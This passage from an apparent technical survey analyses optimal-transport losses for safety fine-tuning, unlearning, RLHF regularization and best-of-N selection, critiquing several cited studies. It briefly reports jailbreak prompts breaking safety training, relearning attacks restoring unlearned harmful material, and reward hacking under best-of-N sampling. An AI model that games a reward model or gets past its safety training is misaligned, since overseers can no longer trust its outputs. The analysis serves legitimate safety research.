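The estimate is also biased upward. Transport cost is convex in the two distributions, so by Jensen's inequality its average over random samples is at least the true cost. This bias is merely pessimistic for an attractive loss, but it is dangerous for a repulsive loss because a harmful model can appear far from the harmful texts. Suppose a model reproduces the collection of 1,000 harmful texts exactly, with equal probability for each, so the true distance is 0. Ten responses from the model and ten texts from the collection will rarely have any in common, and the estimated distance will average about 0.99.

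Some simpler quantities avoid this problem. If the reference is one recorded response, the exact cost is an average over the model's responses, and a sample average estimates it without bias. The same is true of the nearest-example bound when the harmful set is fixed. Cosine costs lie between 0 and 2, so 100 responses give a standard error of at most 0.1, and 10,000 give at most 0.01, in any dimension.

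The error of the Jensen bound and of the energy distance also shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. For example, the expected squared error of an average of $n$ unit embeddings is $(1 - \|m_Q\|^2)/n$, which is at most $1/n$. The plain estimate of $\|m_Q - m_R\|^2$ is slightly too high on average because it includes comparisons of each sample with itself, and leaving these out removes the bias. These cruder lower bounds are therefore more reliable than a sampled Wasserstein distance for a repulsive loss on whole responses.

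Sampling also changes how developers can train the model on the loss. A sampled response is fixed text with no gradient, whereas a next-token distribution depends smoothly on the model's weights. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning, treating each response's cost as a reward or penalty, to make responses with good scores more probable.

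## Repulsive losses: pushing away from harmful responses

The ground cost and the model's existing probabilities both affect where a repulsive loss moves probability, as the three-word example shows.

### How the loss moves each token

Let $y^*$ be the recorded harmful token and $d(y^*, w)$ the cost of moving token $w$ to it. The transport cost is then the model's average cost, $\bar d = \sum_v Q(v)\,d(y^*, v)$. By the formula derived earlier, training to raise it changes the softmax score of each token $w$ in proportion to

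$$Q(w)\,\big(d(y^*, w) - \bar d\big).$$

Suppose the harmful token is "bomb", with the earlier costs of 0.2 for "explosive" and 0.9 for "cake". If the model gives "bomb", "explosive" and "cake" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average cost is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. The score of "bomb" changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.24) = −0.12, the score of "explosive" by 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.24) = −0.012, and the score of "cake" by 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.24) = 0.132. The loss lowers the scores of both "bomb" and its near-synonym "explosive", which is the main reason to use a transport cost here.

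A word's probability can rise even when its score falls, because softmax probabilities depend on how the scores compare with one another. The score for "bomb" falls so much faster than the score for "explosive" that "explosive" picks up about 18 percent of the probability that "bomb" loses.

The result is worse when the model is confident in the harmful word. At probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the average cost is only 0.034. The cost of "explosive", 0.2, is now above that average, so its score rises by 0.013, compared with 0.017 for "cake". Because "explosive" started with four times the probability of "cake", it receives 78 percent of the probability that "bomb" loses. If training followed this gradient in small steps, the probability of "explosive" would climb from 0.08 to about 0.34 before it began to fall. The loss lowers a near-synonym's score only after enough probability has moved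 to distant words to raise the average cost above the near-synonym's cost.

In a real network, all tokens and prompts share the same weights, so these figures give the direction of the push but not its exact outcome.

### Gradient ascent on the likelihood

The standard alternative, gradient ascent, lowers $\log Q(y^*)$ instead of raising it, as ordinary fine-tuning does. It changes the score of $y^*$ by $-(1 - Q(y^*))$ and the score of every other token $w$ by $+Q(w)$.

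| Loss | Probabilities of the three words | "bomb" | "explosive" | "cake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport cost | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.120 | −0.012 | +0.132 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.500 | +0.300 | +0.200 |
| Transport cost | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.031 | +0.013 | +0.017 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.100 | +0.080 | +0.020 |

Developers multiply each loss by its own weight, so only the signs and proportions within a row matter. Gradient ascent raises "explosive" most in both cases because that word is the more probable alternative.

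Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that when gradient ascent lowers the probability of one output, the most probable of the other outputs always gains probability, and all the rest can lose it. The effect grows stronger as the penalized output becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, so it comes from softmax rather than from anything specific to language models. The paper proposes reducing the learning rate for responses that are already improbable.

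A transport cost redirects the squeezing but does not remove it. Its gradient also contains the factor $Q(w)$, so among tokens equally far from "bomb", the most probable one rises fastest.

Gradient ascent's second defect is that its loss has no lower limit. Reducing $Q(y^*)$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 lowers $\log Q(y^*)$ from −6.9 to −13.8, and the push on the token's score is just as strong at the end. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains, the model can keep reducing the loss by lowering the target's score or raising the scores of other tokens. With a cosine cost, by contrast, the transport cost cannot exceed 2.

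#### Collapse in practice

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WPN*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers from two families of small open models. They trained on 500 prompts that the original model had answered harmfully. After training, the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model answered 65.6 percent of those prompts harmlessly, but its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 64.4 percent to 0.1 percent. The smallest OPT model's accuracy fell from 38.9 percent to zero.

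Most of the other evidence comes from research on unlearning. A common benchmark, TOFU, contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and a model must forget some of them and remember the rest. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat and compared the result with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 1 percent of the authors, the two models matched best at the sixth training step, and the match then got drastically worse. On the 5 percent task, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

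More recent experiments gave similar results. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers about the remaining authors overlapped with the correct ones. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap from 0.901 to 0.001. One of their examples shows that the objective itself is at fault, because it favors gibberish over a fluent wrong answer. They scored three answers to a question about an author by average log-likelihood, which gradient ascent lowers. The original model's answer, close to the memorized text, scored −0.007, a fluent but wrong answer from a retrained model scored −0.998, and the word "keen" repeated many times scored −1.5.

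*ShadowBench* (2026) tested newer models. On Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent cut the overlap with the unwanted answers from 0.288 to 0.099, but accuracy on a sanity check fell from 100 to 48.4 percent. On Qwen3-8B, the overlap fell only to 0.272, and sanity-check accuracy still dropped to 76.8 percent.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed to weaken the push as the model forgets. Let $Q_0$ be the model before unlearning and $y$ an unwanted response to prompt $x$. Their loss, negative preference optimization (NPO), is

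$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,Q(y \mid x)^\beta}{Q(y \mid x)^\beta + Q_0(y \mid x)^\beta}.$$

The multiplier starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the response is a hundred times less probable than at the start. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.77 at that point, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, the weights drift from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

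When the task was to forget 10 percent of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining data achieved meaningful forgetting and kept the model useful. The ordinary training also helped with forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

They also tracked the KL divergence between the unlearned model and the original on the unwanted questions. It grew very large under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO, where the model's answers were fluent but wrong. They concluded that this divergence may be a poor objective to maximize, a caution that applies to any repulsive distance.

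NPO did less well in later tests. Lu, Pan and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.318 on the remaining authors after NPO, far above gradient ascent but far below the original 0.901. They point out that the objective is bounded but still favours improbable text, which may be nonsense. In *ShadowBench*, NPO with a KL penalty left Llama-3-8B with a sanity-check accuracy of 36.5 percent, lower than with gradient ascent.

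A vanishing push can also make forgotten material easier to recover. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 20 of the forgotten examples and tested them on the others. The models recovered much of the forgotten material under all 14 unlearning methods tried, including NPO and seven variants designed to be more robust. For losses like NPO, they attribute this to the push fading as a token's probability approaches zero, so training on the data to keep stops the model before it reaches the level a retrained model would. Adding a term that keeps pushing reduced the average overlap after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18, but it also reduced a score for usefulness on the remaining data from 0.27 to 0.11.

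The transport loss fits their definition of a fading push. It changes the score of $y^*$ by $-Q(y^*)\,\bar d$. For a cosine cost, the size of this change is at most $2Q(y^*)$, so it shrinks to zero as the token's probability does. This protects the model from the endless push of gradient ascent, but it also suggests a little fine-tuning might bring the harmful answers back. Yin and colleagues did not include a transport loss among their 14 methods.

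### The farthest distribution is a single token

A bounded loss can still have a bad optimum. To find the optimum of a repulsive transport loss, consider two model distributions $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ with cheapest plans $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ to the same reference $R$. For any $s$ between 0 and 1, the mixed plan $(1-s)\gamma_0 + s\gamma_1$ is a valid plan from the mixture $(1-s)Q_0 + sQ_1$ to $R$. The cheapest plan can cost no more than this one, so

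$$\mathrm{OT}\big((1-s)Q_0 + sQ_1,\, R\big) \le (1-s)\,\mathrm{OT}(Q_0, R) + s\,\mathrm{OT}(Q_1, R).$$

The transport cost is therefore convex in the model's distribution. Now treat $Q$ as a mixture of distributions that each put everything on one token. Such a distribution has only one valid plan, whose price is the token's average cost to the reference. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

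$$\mathrm{OT}(Q, R) \le \sum_v Q(v) \sum_w R(w)\,d(v, w) \le \max_v \sum_w R(w)\,d(v, w).$$

A model can reach the right-hand side by putting all its probability on the token with the highest average cost. When the reference is a single harmful token, the highest-cost token is the one farthest from it.

With three words, the optimum is a model that always outputs "cake". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model's constant output could be a fragment of program code or a syllable from another script, because the loss has no term that rewards continuing the sentence. A sensible refusal might begin with "I", but if "I" is at distance 0.8 from the harmful token and a stray bracket is at 1.1, the loss is lower for the bracket.

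Models stay away from this optimum because developers also train them on ordinary examples, which penalizes changes that would spoil normal text, and stop after a few passes through the data. The loss also compares distributions only along the recorded harmful response. At the fifth position, for example, the model's input includes the first four harmful tokens. When the model later starts a response differently, it enters contexts that the repulsive loss never covered and relies on its general abilities. The loss can therefore discourage the model from beginning a harmful answer, but it does not directly control what the model writes instead.

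*BLADE* (2026) avoids a single-token optimum by using a loss for unwanted text that rewards a more even next-token distribution, up to a set threshold. This keeps the loss bounded, although a nearly even distribution over the vocabulary would not produce sensible text either.

### The averaged loss rewards concentration

The loss that Lu and colleagues maximize, $\|m_Q - e_{y^*}\|^2$, equals twice the exact cosine cost minus the model's spread, as shown earlier. Differentiating it gives the change in each token's score:

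$$2\,Q(w)\Big[\big(d(y^*, w) - \bar d\big) + \big(e_w \cdot m_Q - \|m_Q\|^2\big)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the exact transport gradient. The second is positive for tokens whose embeddings point toward the model's current average embedding, so it favours tokens that already have high probability under the model.

Suppose the harmful token already has zero probability, and the model splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens whose embeddings are perpendicular to the harmful one and to each other. Both tokens have a transport cost of 1, so the exact loss doesn't change their probabilities. The averaged loss raises the score of the more probable token by 0.096 and lowers the other by the same amount. Its value keeps improving, from 1.52 to 2, until one token has all the probability.

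This also affects near-synonyms. If the costs in the three-word example are cosine distances, with "explosive" at 0.8 from "cake", then at probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the averaged loss changes the scores by −0.144 for "bomb", +0.022 for "explosive" and +0.122 for "cake". The exact cost lowered the score for "explosive", but the averaged loss raises it, because "bomb" dominates the model's average embedding and "explosive" is close to "bomb".

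At probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the averaged loss changes the scores by −0.0076, +0.0054 and +0.0022, so "explosive" rises most. The push on "bomb" is also only a quarter as strong as with the exact cost. In general, this push equals $-2Q(y^*)\|m_Q - e_{y^*}\|^2$, and the squared distance is tiny when the model is almost certain of the harmful token. The averaged loss does lower the scores of near-synonyms later on, changing that of "explosive" by −0.18 once the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

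### Training with 100 harmful examples

Lu and colleagues provide the main direct test of a repulsive transport loss on language models. They started with four base models (Llama 7B, Llama 13B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), which had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions or refuse. The training data combined 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, with between 100 and 1,000 harmful answers to toxic prompts. They collected the harmful answers by fine-tuning each base model on ordinary instructions, after which it would answer any prompt, and keeping the responses that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The transport calculation added only 1 to 2 percent to the time per training step.

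They then gave each model 518 toxic prompts from four collections and counted the responses that the moderation tool flagged as harmful. The table shows their total counts across the four collections. In each cell, the transport loss comes first and the likelihood penalty, $-\log(1 - Q(y \mid x))$, comes second.

| Harmful training examples | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
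| 1,000 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| 500 | 1 / 13 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| 300 | 4 / 12 | 3 / 1 | 7 / 9 | 8 / 8 |
| 100 | 5 / 55 | 6 / 74 | 5 / 62 | 10 / 16 |

With 100 harmful examples, Llama 7B gave 5 harmful responses after transport training and 55 after training with the likelihood penalty. The gaps were just as large for Llama 13B and Mistral, but much smaller for Llama 3.1. With 300 or more examples, the two losses performed about equally on every model except Llama 7B. The advantage of transport training was also concentrated in one kind of harm. Of the 207 harmful responses under the likelihood penalty with 100 examples, 147 came from I-CoNa, a collection of requests for hateful speech.

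Lu and colleagues also compared their loss with imitating safe answers, the approach used in the earlier Safety-Tuned Llamas. When trained on 100 safe answers instead of the 100 harmful ones, the four models gave between 75 and 88 harmful responses. This strongly favors repulsion, but the comparison may be uneven. Lu and colleagues tuned the weight of their own penalty for each setting. For Llama 7B, it rose from 0.83 with 1,000 examples to 9 with 100, which kept the total emphasis on harmful data roughly constant. They list no such weight for the imitation method, so its 100 examples may have had much less influence on training.

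Transport training did not visibly reduce the quality of answers to general prompts. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o mini compared each model's answers to 805 such prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. It chose Llama 7B's answers 57.4 percent of the time after transport training, 56.1 percent after ordinary fine-tuning alone and 54.5 percent with the likelihood penalty. The transport loss scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all four models, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. With 805 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so these differences may not reflect a real improvement.

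The harm counts come from the same moderation tool that selected the training examples, so any kind of harm it misses is missed in both training and testing. A second classifier, which scores harm from 0 to 5, showed the same downward trend. Neither tool checks whether a harmless response to a toxic prompt makes sense.

Deliberate attacks also succeeded much more often than plain requests. Training on 100 harmful examples stopped nearly all harmful answers to plain requests, but when GPT-4o wrote prompts designed to break that training, 63.0 percent of its attacks succeeded. Training on 1,000 examples lowered that to 19.6 percent. The imitation method did worse in both cases, at 69.6 percent with 100 examples and 60.0 percent with 1,000.

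### Does the gain come from meaning?

According to Lu and colleagues, the transport loss gets its results because it penalizes both the recorded harmful tokens and tokens with similar meanings, so the model learns more from each example. Their comparison with the likelihood penalty cannot establish this, because the transport loss also measures each position of the response separately, while the likelihood penalty depends on one number for the whole response.

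That difference could matter a lot. The gradient of the likelihood penalty contains the factor $Q(y \mid x)/(1 - Q(y \mid x))$. If $Q(y \mid x)$ is the product of the token probabilities, a response of 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003, and the penalty has almost no effect. The penalty did work with 1,000 examples, so Lu and colleagues probably averaged over tokens, as in ORPO, the method they adapted. Even then, the same factor would scale the push at every position, whereas the transport loss can keep pushing on a token that is still likely after it has stopped pushing on the others.

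The missing control is a transport loss with no meaning in it. Setting the cost from $y^*$ to every other token at 1 gives

$$\sum_{w \ne y^*} Q(w) = 1 - Q(y^*),$$

which also works position by position but treats "explosive" and "cake" alike. At probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising it changes the scores by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. These are the gradient-ascent values multiplied by $Q(y^*)$, so the push fades as the harmful token disappears, much as it does in NPO with $\beta = 1$. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same pattern for reinforcement learning that penalizes a sampled token: every alternative rises in proportion to its current probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and warns that it starves less likely but valid alternatives.

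In their appendix, Lu and colleagues add results for two more models, a larger dataset and jailbreak attacks, but they don't test $1 - Q(y^*)$ there or in the main text. If training with that loss also left Llama 7B with about 5 harmful responses, semantics would explain little of the gain. A result near 55 harmful responses would support their account.

Because training used the averaged loss rather than the exact cost, a second control would be useful. Shuffling the embeddings among the tokens would preserve the set of distances and the preference for concentrated output but remove the link between distance and meaning. Each control would need its own tuned weight, since the size of the gradient changes with the costs.

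Either semantic similarity or the separate signal that the loss extracts from every token could explain the results so far, since both should help most when examples are scarce. The gradient gives some reason to doubt the semantic explanation, because the averaged loss at first raises the probability of near-synonyms of a token the model strongly prefers. It lowers their probability only later in training, and how much this contributed to the results is unknown.

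### Excess refusals and answers in other languages

The training data contained no refusals, so Lu and colleagues hoped that their models would not refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They tested this on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 toxic ones. Early in training, the models rarely refused the harmless prompts but were not very safe. As they became safer, they refused more of the harmless prompts. This tradeoff was about the same for the transport loss, the likelihood penalty and imitation of safe answers.

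Refusals in the training data therefore cannot be the only cause of excess refusals. The gradient suggests another. Training on the harmful examples makes the model less likely to answer prompts that contain alarming words, and nothing in the loss distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same words. Once a direct answer becomes less likely, a refusal is a natural alternative for both kinds of request, because the base model's pretraining text includes refusals.

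To teach the distinction, Lu and colleagues took toxic words from their harmful prompts and generated 3,335 harmless prompts that used them. Another language model, Mixtral, wrote the answers. Llama 7B trained on this larger dataset was less safe than before. When Lu and colleagues raised the penalty weight to compensate, the model began to answer in languages other than English.

They blame the machine-written answers, citing research in which training on AI-generated text degrades a model. The earlier experiments support this explanation, since they did not use those answers and the problem did not appear. But the 20,000 Alpaca examples also came from a language model, and training on them had not caused the problem.

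Another possible explanation is that a repulsive loss rewards any token far from the harmful one, and words in another language may be farther from an English word than any sensible English reply is. A higher penalty weight strengthens this reward relative to the ordinary training that keeps the model fluent, which would explain why the foreign-language answers increased with the weight.

Embedding distances cannot be the full explanation, however, because the same thing happened under the likelihood penalty, which does not use them. Both losses push the model away from English text without specifying what it should produce instead. The added data may have made this worse by rewarding direct answers to prompts full of toxic words, so the penalty had to work against those answers. Raising the weight to the same level without the added data would show whether the push alone is enough, and replacing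 Mixtral's answers with human-written ones would test the authors' explanation.

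## Attractive losses: staying near a reference distribution

The convexity that drives a repulsive loss to a single extreme token works in an attractive loss's favour. Suppose training mixes a share $s$ of the reference $R$ into the model's distribution $Q$. If leaving probability in place costs nothing, the inequality from the last section gives

$$\mathrm{OT}\big((1-s)Q + sR,\, R\big) \le (1-s)\,\mathrm{OT}(Q, R) + s\,\mathrm{OT}(R, R) = (1-s)\,\mathrm{OT}(Q, R).$$

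Moving a distribution a tenth of the way to the reference reduces the transport cost by at least a tenth. Every distribution therefore has a downhill path, and the space of distributions has no local minimum, other than a global one, where training could get stuck. If the cost is a metric, that path can end only at the reference.

However, a network does not move freely through that space, because it sets probabilities through softmax scores and shared weights. Suppose the reference puts all its probability on "cake", and the model gives "bomb" 0.98 and "explosive" and "cake" 0.01 each. With the earlier costs, the attractive transport loss raises the score of "cake" by only 0.009, because its gradient contains the factor $Q(v)$, which is 0.01 for "cake". Negative log-likelihood raises it by 0.99. A model trained on a transport loss alone therefore learns slowly from a confident mistake, which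 is a good reason to combine the two losses.

### EMO

Before Lu and colleagues used the cosine cost for repulsion, Ren and colleagues had used it for attraction in EMO, which combines the product-plan bound with the ordinary likelihood loss. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, on six text collections and compared the output with human text using MAUVE, a similarity score out of 100. EMO beat likelihood training on all six, by an average of 6.2 points for GPT-2 and 4.3 for OPT. After brief fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, LLaMA-7B averaged 79.0 percent accuracy on eight language-understanding tasks with EMO and 75.4 percent with likelihood training.

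Recording one next token per example does not fully avoid the flaw that Ren and colleagues found in the product bound, which favours a single token when the reference is spread out. If a context recurs in the data and token $w$ follows it with frequency $R(w)$, the average of the exact single-token costs is

$$\sum_w R(w) \sum_v Q(v)\,c(v, w),$$

which is the product bound again. Suppose safe answers to a borderline request begin with "Sorry" 60 percent of the time and "Sure" 40 percent, and the cost between the two words is 0.5. A model that always begins with "Sorry" has an average loss of 0.20, and one that matches the data has 0.24. The transport term alone would therefore teach the model to refuse every time. With an equally weighted likelihood term, the best probability for "Sorry" is about 0.62, so the distortion nearly disappears.

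One experiment by Ren and colleagues shows a pattern that this pull toward central tokens could produce. They trained GPT-2 on text written by a larger model whose probabilities they could inspect. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. The larger model's perplexity on GPT-2's output was 56 after EMO, compared with 114 after likelihood training, but GPT-2's own perplexity on held-out text rose from 70 to 75. The EMO-trained model wrote fewer implausible things but covered the reference distribution slightly less well. Ren and colleagues attribute the rise to EMO allowing plausible alternatives to the recorded token.

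### Wasserstein policy regularization

Na and colleagues apply attraction during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Here the reference $R$ is another language model, the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. With $r(x, y)$ for the reward model's score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q_\theta}\Big[\, r(x, y) - \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon\big(Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; R(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big],$$

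where $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ is the smoothed transport cost that the Sinkhorn algorithm computes, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back.

#### From dual variables to per-token penalties

Reinforcement learning algorithms need a score for each token the model samples. The usual KL penalty provides one, $\log(Q(v)/R(v))$, whose average over sampled tokens is the KL divergence. A transport cost depends on a plan for the whole vocabulary, so it has no such per-token formula.

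Its dual form supplies a substitute. At the optimum, the dual variable $u(v)$ is the rate at which the transport cost rises as the model puts more probability on $v$, up to a constant that is the same for every token. Na and colleagues subtract $\beta\,u(y_t)$ from the reward at each position and pass the result to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The Sinkhorn algorithm produces $u(v) = \varepsilon \log a(v)$ from its scaling factors, so the penalty needs no extra computation once the plan has converged. (The published algorithm prints this formula with a minus sign, which would reward drift. The paper's own derivation implies a plus sign, so the minus is probably a misprint.)

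Suppose the vocabulary is "cat", "kitten" and "table", with a cost of 0.2 between "cat" and "kitten" and 0.9 between either of them and "table". The accompanying table shows both penalties when smoothing is negligible.

| Token | Reference | Model | KL penalty | Transport penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.39 | 0 |
| kitten | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.2 |
| table | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 0.9 |

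The KL penalty is highest for "kitten", whose probability grew by the largest factor, while the transport penalty is highest for "table", whose probability must move the farthest.

Adding a constant to the last column does not change which of the three words training prefers, and Na and colleagues' theorem drops the constant. The constant can matter over a full response, because penalties at later positions also count toward the tokens that led there. If it varies with the preceding text, training can favour some openings for reasons unrelated to distance. Shifting $u$ at each position so that its average under the model equals the transport cost fixes this. The KL penalty needs no shift because it already has the right average. In the example, the average of $u$ is 0.37 and the transport cost is 0.26, so every entry should fall by 0.11.

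#### The two truncations

The two shortcuts described earlier keep the Sinkhorn table $K(v, w) = e^{-c(v,w)/\varepsilon}$ manageable. Na and colleagues compute the table once before training and set the entries for all but each token's nearest neighbours to zero, which is equivalent to making $c(v, w)$ infinite for those pairs. Keeping only the most probable tokens at each position then leaves at most 258 entries. The sampled token is always among them, so it always has a penalty to look up.

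Computing the penalties took 0.117 hours per 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.005 for KL. A thousand steps took about four and a half hours in total, so this accounts for the 2.5 percent increase in training time. Memory use increased more, with the peak on one processor rising from 64 to 79 gigabytes, mostly to hold the table.

Infinite distances between tokens suit an attractive loss, as explained earlier, but in a repulsive loss they would give an unlimited reward for moving any probability outside the neighbourhood of the harmful token. They would also treat all distant tokens the same, so a refusal, a stray bracket and an unrelated insult would all count as infinitely far away.

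#### Results

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and on dialogue from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4o compared the outputs in five rounds of 50 prompts. The transport-trained model had a win rate of 0.608 against the KL-trained model on TL;DR and 0.616 on HH-RLHF. With 250 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.03, so both win rates are clearly above 0.5. The advantage was smaller for two other models, with win rates of 0.532 for Gemma-7B on TL;DR and 0.560 for Qwen1.5-1.8B on HH-RLHF.

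It is less clear that accounting for meaning produced the gain. Total variation is a transport distance with the same cost between any two different tokens. It won only 5.2 percent of its comparisons with KL on TL;DR, but the way it was implemented may explain this. The penalty that Na and colleagues list for it is $\tfrac{1}{2}|1 - R(v)/Q(v)|$ for a sampled token $v$. In the example above, this is 1.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "kitten" and 0.33 for "table". The average is correct, but PPO treats each value as a fixed deduction from the reward, so the largest deduction falls on the word that the model should use more. Their forward KL penalty has the same defect, and it won 4.0 percent of its comparisons. Na and colleagues attribute both failures to exploding probability ratios. A fairer control would be their Sinkhorn method with the same cost between any two different tokens.

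The ablations on TL;DR are also ambiguous. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave a win rate of 0.644, a change within the margin of error. Using token embeddings from the larger Gemma-7B to compute the token distances for Gemma-2B lowered it to 0.556. With only five Sinkhorn iterations the win rate fell to 0.328, which suggests that accuracy matters, but it was also lower with 30 iterations than with ten. If the method helps because it captures meaning accurately, a more accurate distance should not lower the win rate.

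During training on TL;DR, the transport and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917. A line fitted to predict the transport penalty from the KL penalty had a slope of 0.579 after rescaling, and Na and colleagues conclude that their penalty tends to be more lenient. Leniency could explain part of the improvement, although they tuned $\beta$ separately for each method. The transport penalty followed meaning somewhat better when they compared responses from the trained and reference models using BERTScore, an embedding-based measure of similarity. On HH-RLHF, the correlation between similarity and a lower penalty was 0.17 for transport and 0.02 for KL.

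None of these results measure safety. Although HH-RLHF includes preferences about harmlessness, for that dataset GPT-4o was asked only which response was "more helpful". A detailed answer to a dangerous request could win such a comparison, so the win rate of 0.616 does not show whether the model is safer or less safe than the KL-trained one.

### Choosing among sampled responses

Attraction can also work without training, in best-of-$N$ sampling, which returns the one of $N$ responses that a reward model scores highest. As $N$ grows, the reward model is more likely to have overrated the selected response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in this setting by a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the measured reward and the KL divergence from the original model keep rising.

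To counter this, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, penalize responses that are unlike the others. Their method returns the sample $y$ that maximizes

$$r(x, y) - \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(y, y_i),$$

where $c$ is the cosine distance between sentence embeddings. Because the method returns a single response, the average is the exact transport cost to the sample. The comparison is between whole responses, which avoids the trouble with adding up token costs.

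They prefer this to a KL penalty because KL treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated outputs and is hard to estimate accurately from small samples. For one prompt, their KL values for 128 responses ranged from 627 to 5,870.

When $\beta$ is very large, the reward no longer affects the choice, and the method returns the most central response. This is another form of the one-token optimum of EMO's bound. A random draw from the samples would reproduce the reference distribution on average, but minimizing the penalty always selects the most central response.

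Ichihara and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, with 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They selected responses with five reward models and used a sixth, Eurus-RM-7B, as the judge. The table gives percentage win rates against plain best-of-$N$. The length penalty, a simple alternative, subtracts $\beta$ divided by the number of tokens and so favours longer answers.

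| Reward model for selection | Rank correlation with judge | Transport penalty | Length penalty | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 46.3 |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
| OASST | 0.37 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 26.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 7.1 |

The transport penalty helped substantially only when the reward model used for selection barely agreed with the judge. With SHP-Large, choosing a response at random beat best-of-$N$, and choosing the most central response without using a reward won 57.4 percent of the time. With the three better reward models, the transport penalty made almost no difference, and counting tokens did about as well. The judge is a general preference model, so a win on these prompts is only indirect evidence of less harm.

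The gains came from the first version of the method, but Ichihara and colleagues derived their protection against flawed rewards for a second version, which chooses a probability distribution over the $N$ responses. Each response's share of $1/N$ moves to whichever response has the highest reward after subtracting $\beta$ times the transport cost. A large $\beta$ keeps every share where it started, so the result is a random draw that includes the bad responses. On the harmlessness prompts, this version won between 49.7 and 51.2 percent of the time. For three of the five reward models, the best $\beta$ was the smallest value tried, which nearly removes the penalty. The proof also applies the single-function dual to cosine distance, where the dual gives only a lower bound on the transport cost.

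There are regularizers other than transport. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-$N$ is optimal for win rate if $N$ is well tuned, but is still vulnerable to reward hacking. It proposes a different penalty, under which drawing more samples does not reduce performance.

### PLOT

*PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct safety measurements for an attractive transport loss. From pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it computes how often each token occurs in each group. To get the target distribution, it takes the difference $\delta(v)$ between the two frequencies, adds a constant to make every value non-negative, and rescales the values to sum to 1. It then adds the resulting transport loss as an extra term in standard fine-tuning methods.

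The cost between two tokens is the difference between the lengths of their embeddings, $\big|\,\|e_v\| - \|e_w\|\,\big|$. This puts all tokens on a line, where sorting solves the transport problem exactly. It also discards the direction of each embedding, which is the only information cosine distance uses to compare meaning, so two unrelated words with embeddings of equal length are at distance zero.

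The target is odd as well. If the most negative difference is $-m$ and the vocabulary has $n$ tokens, the target probability of token $v$ is

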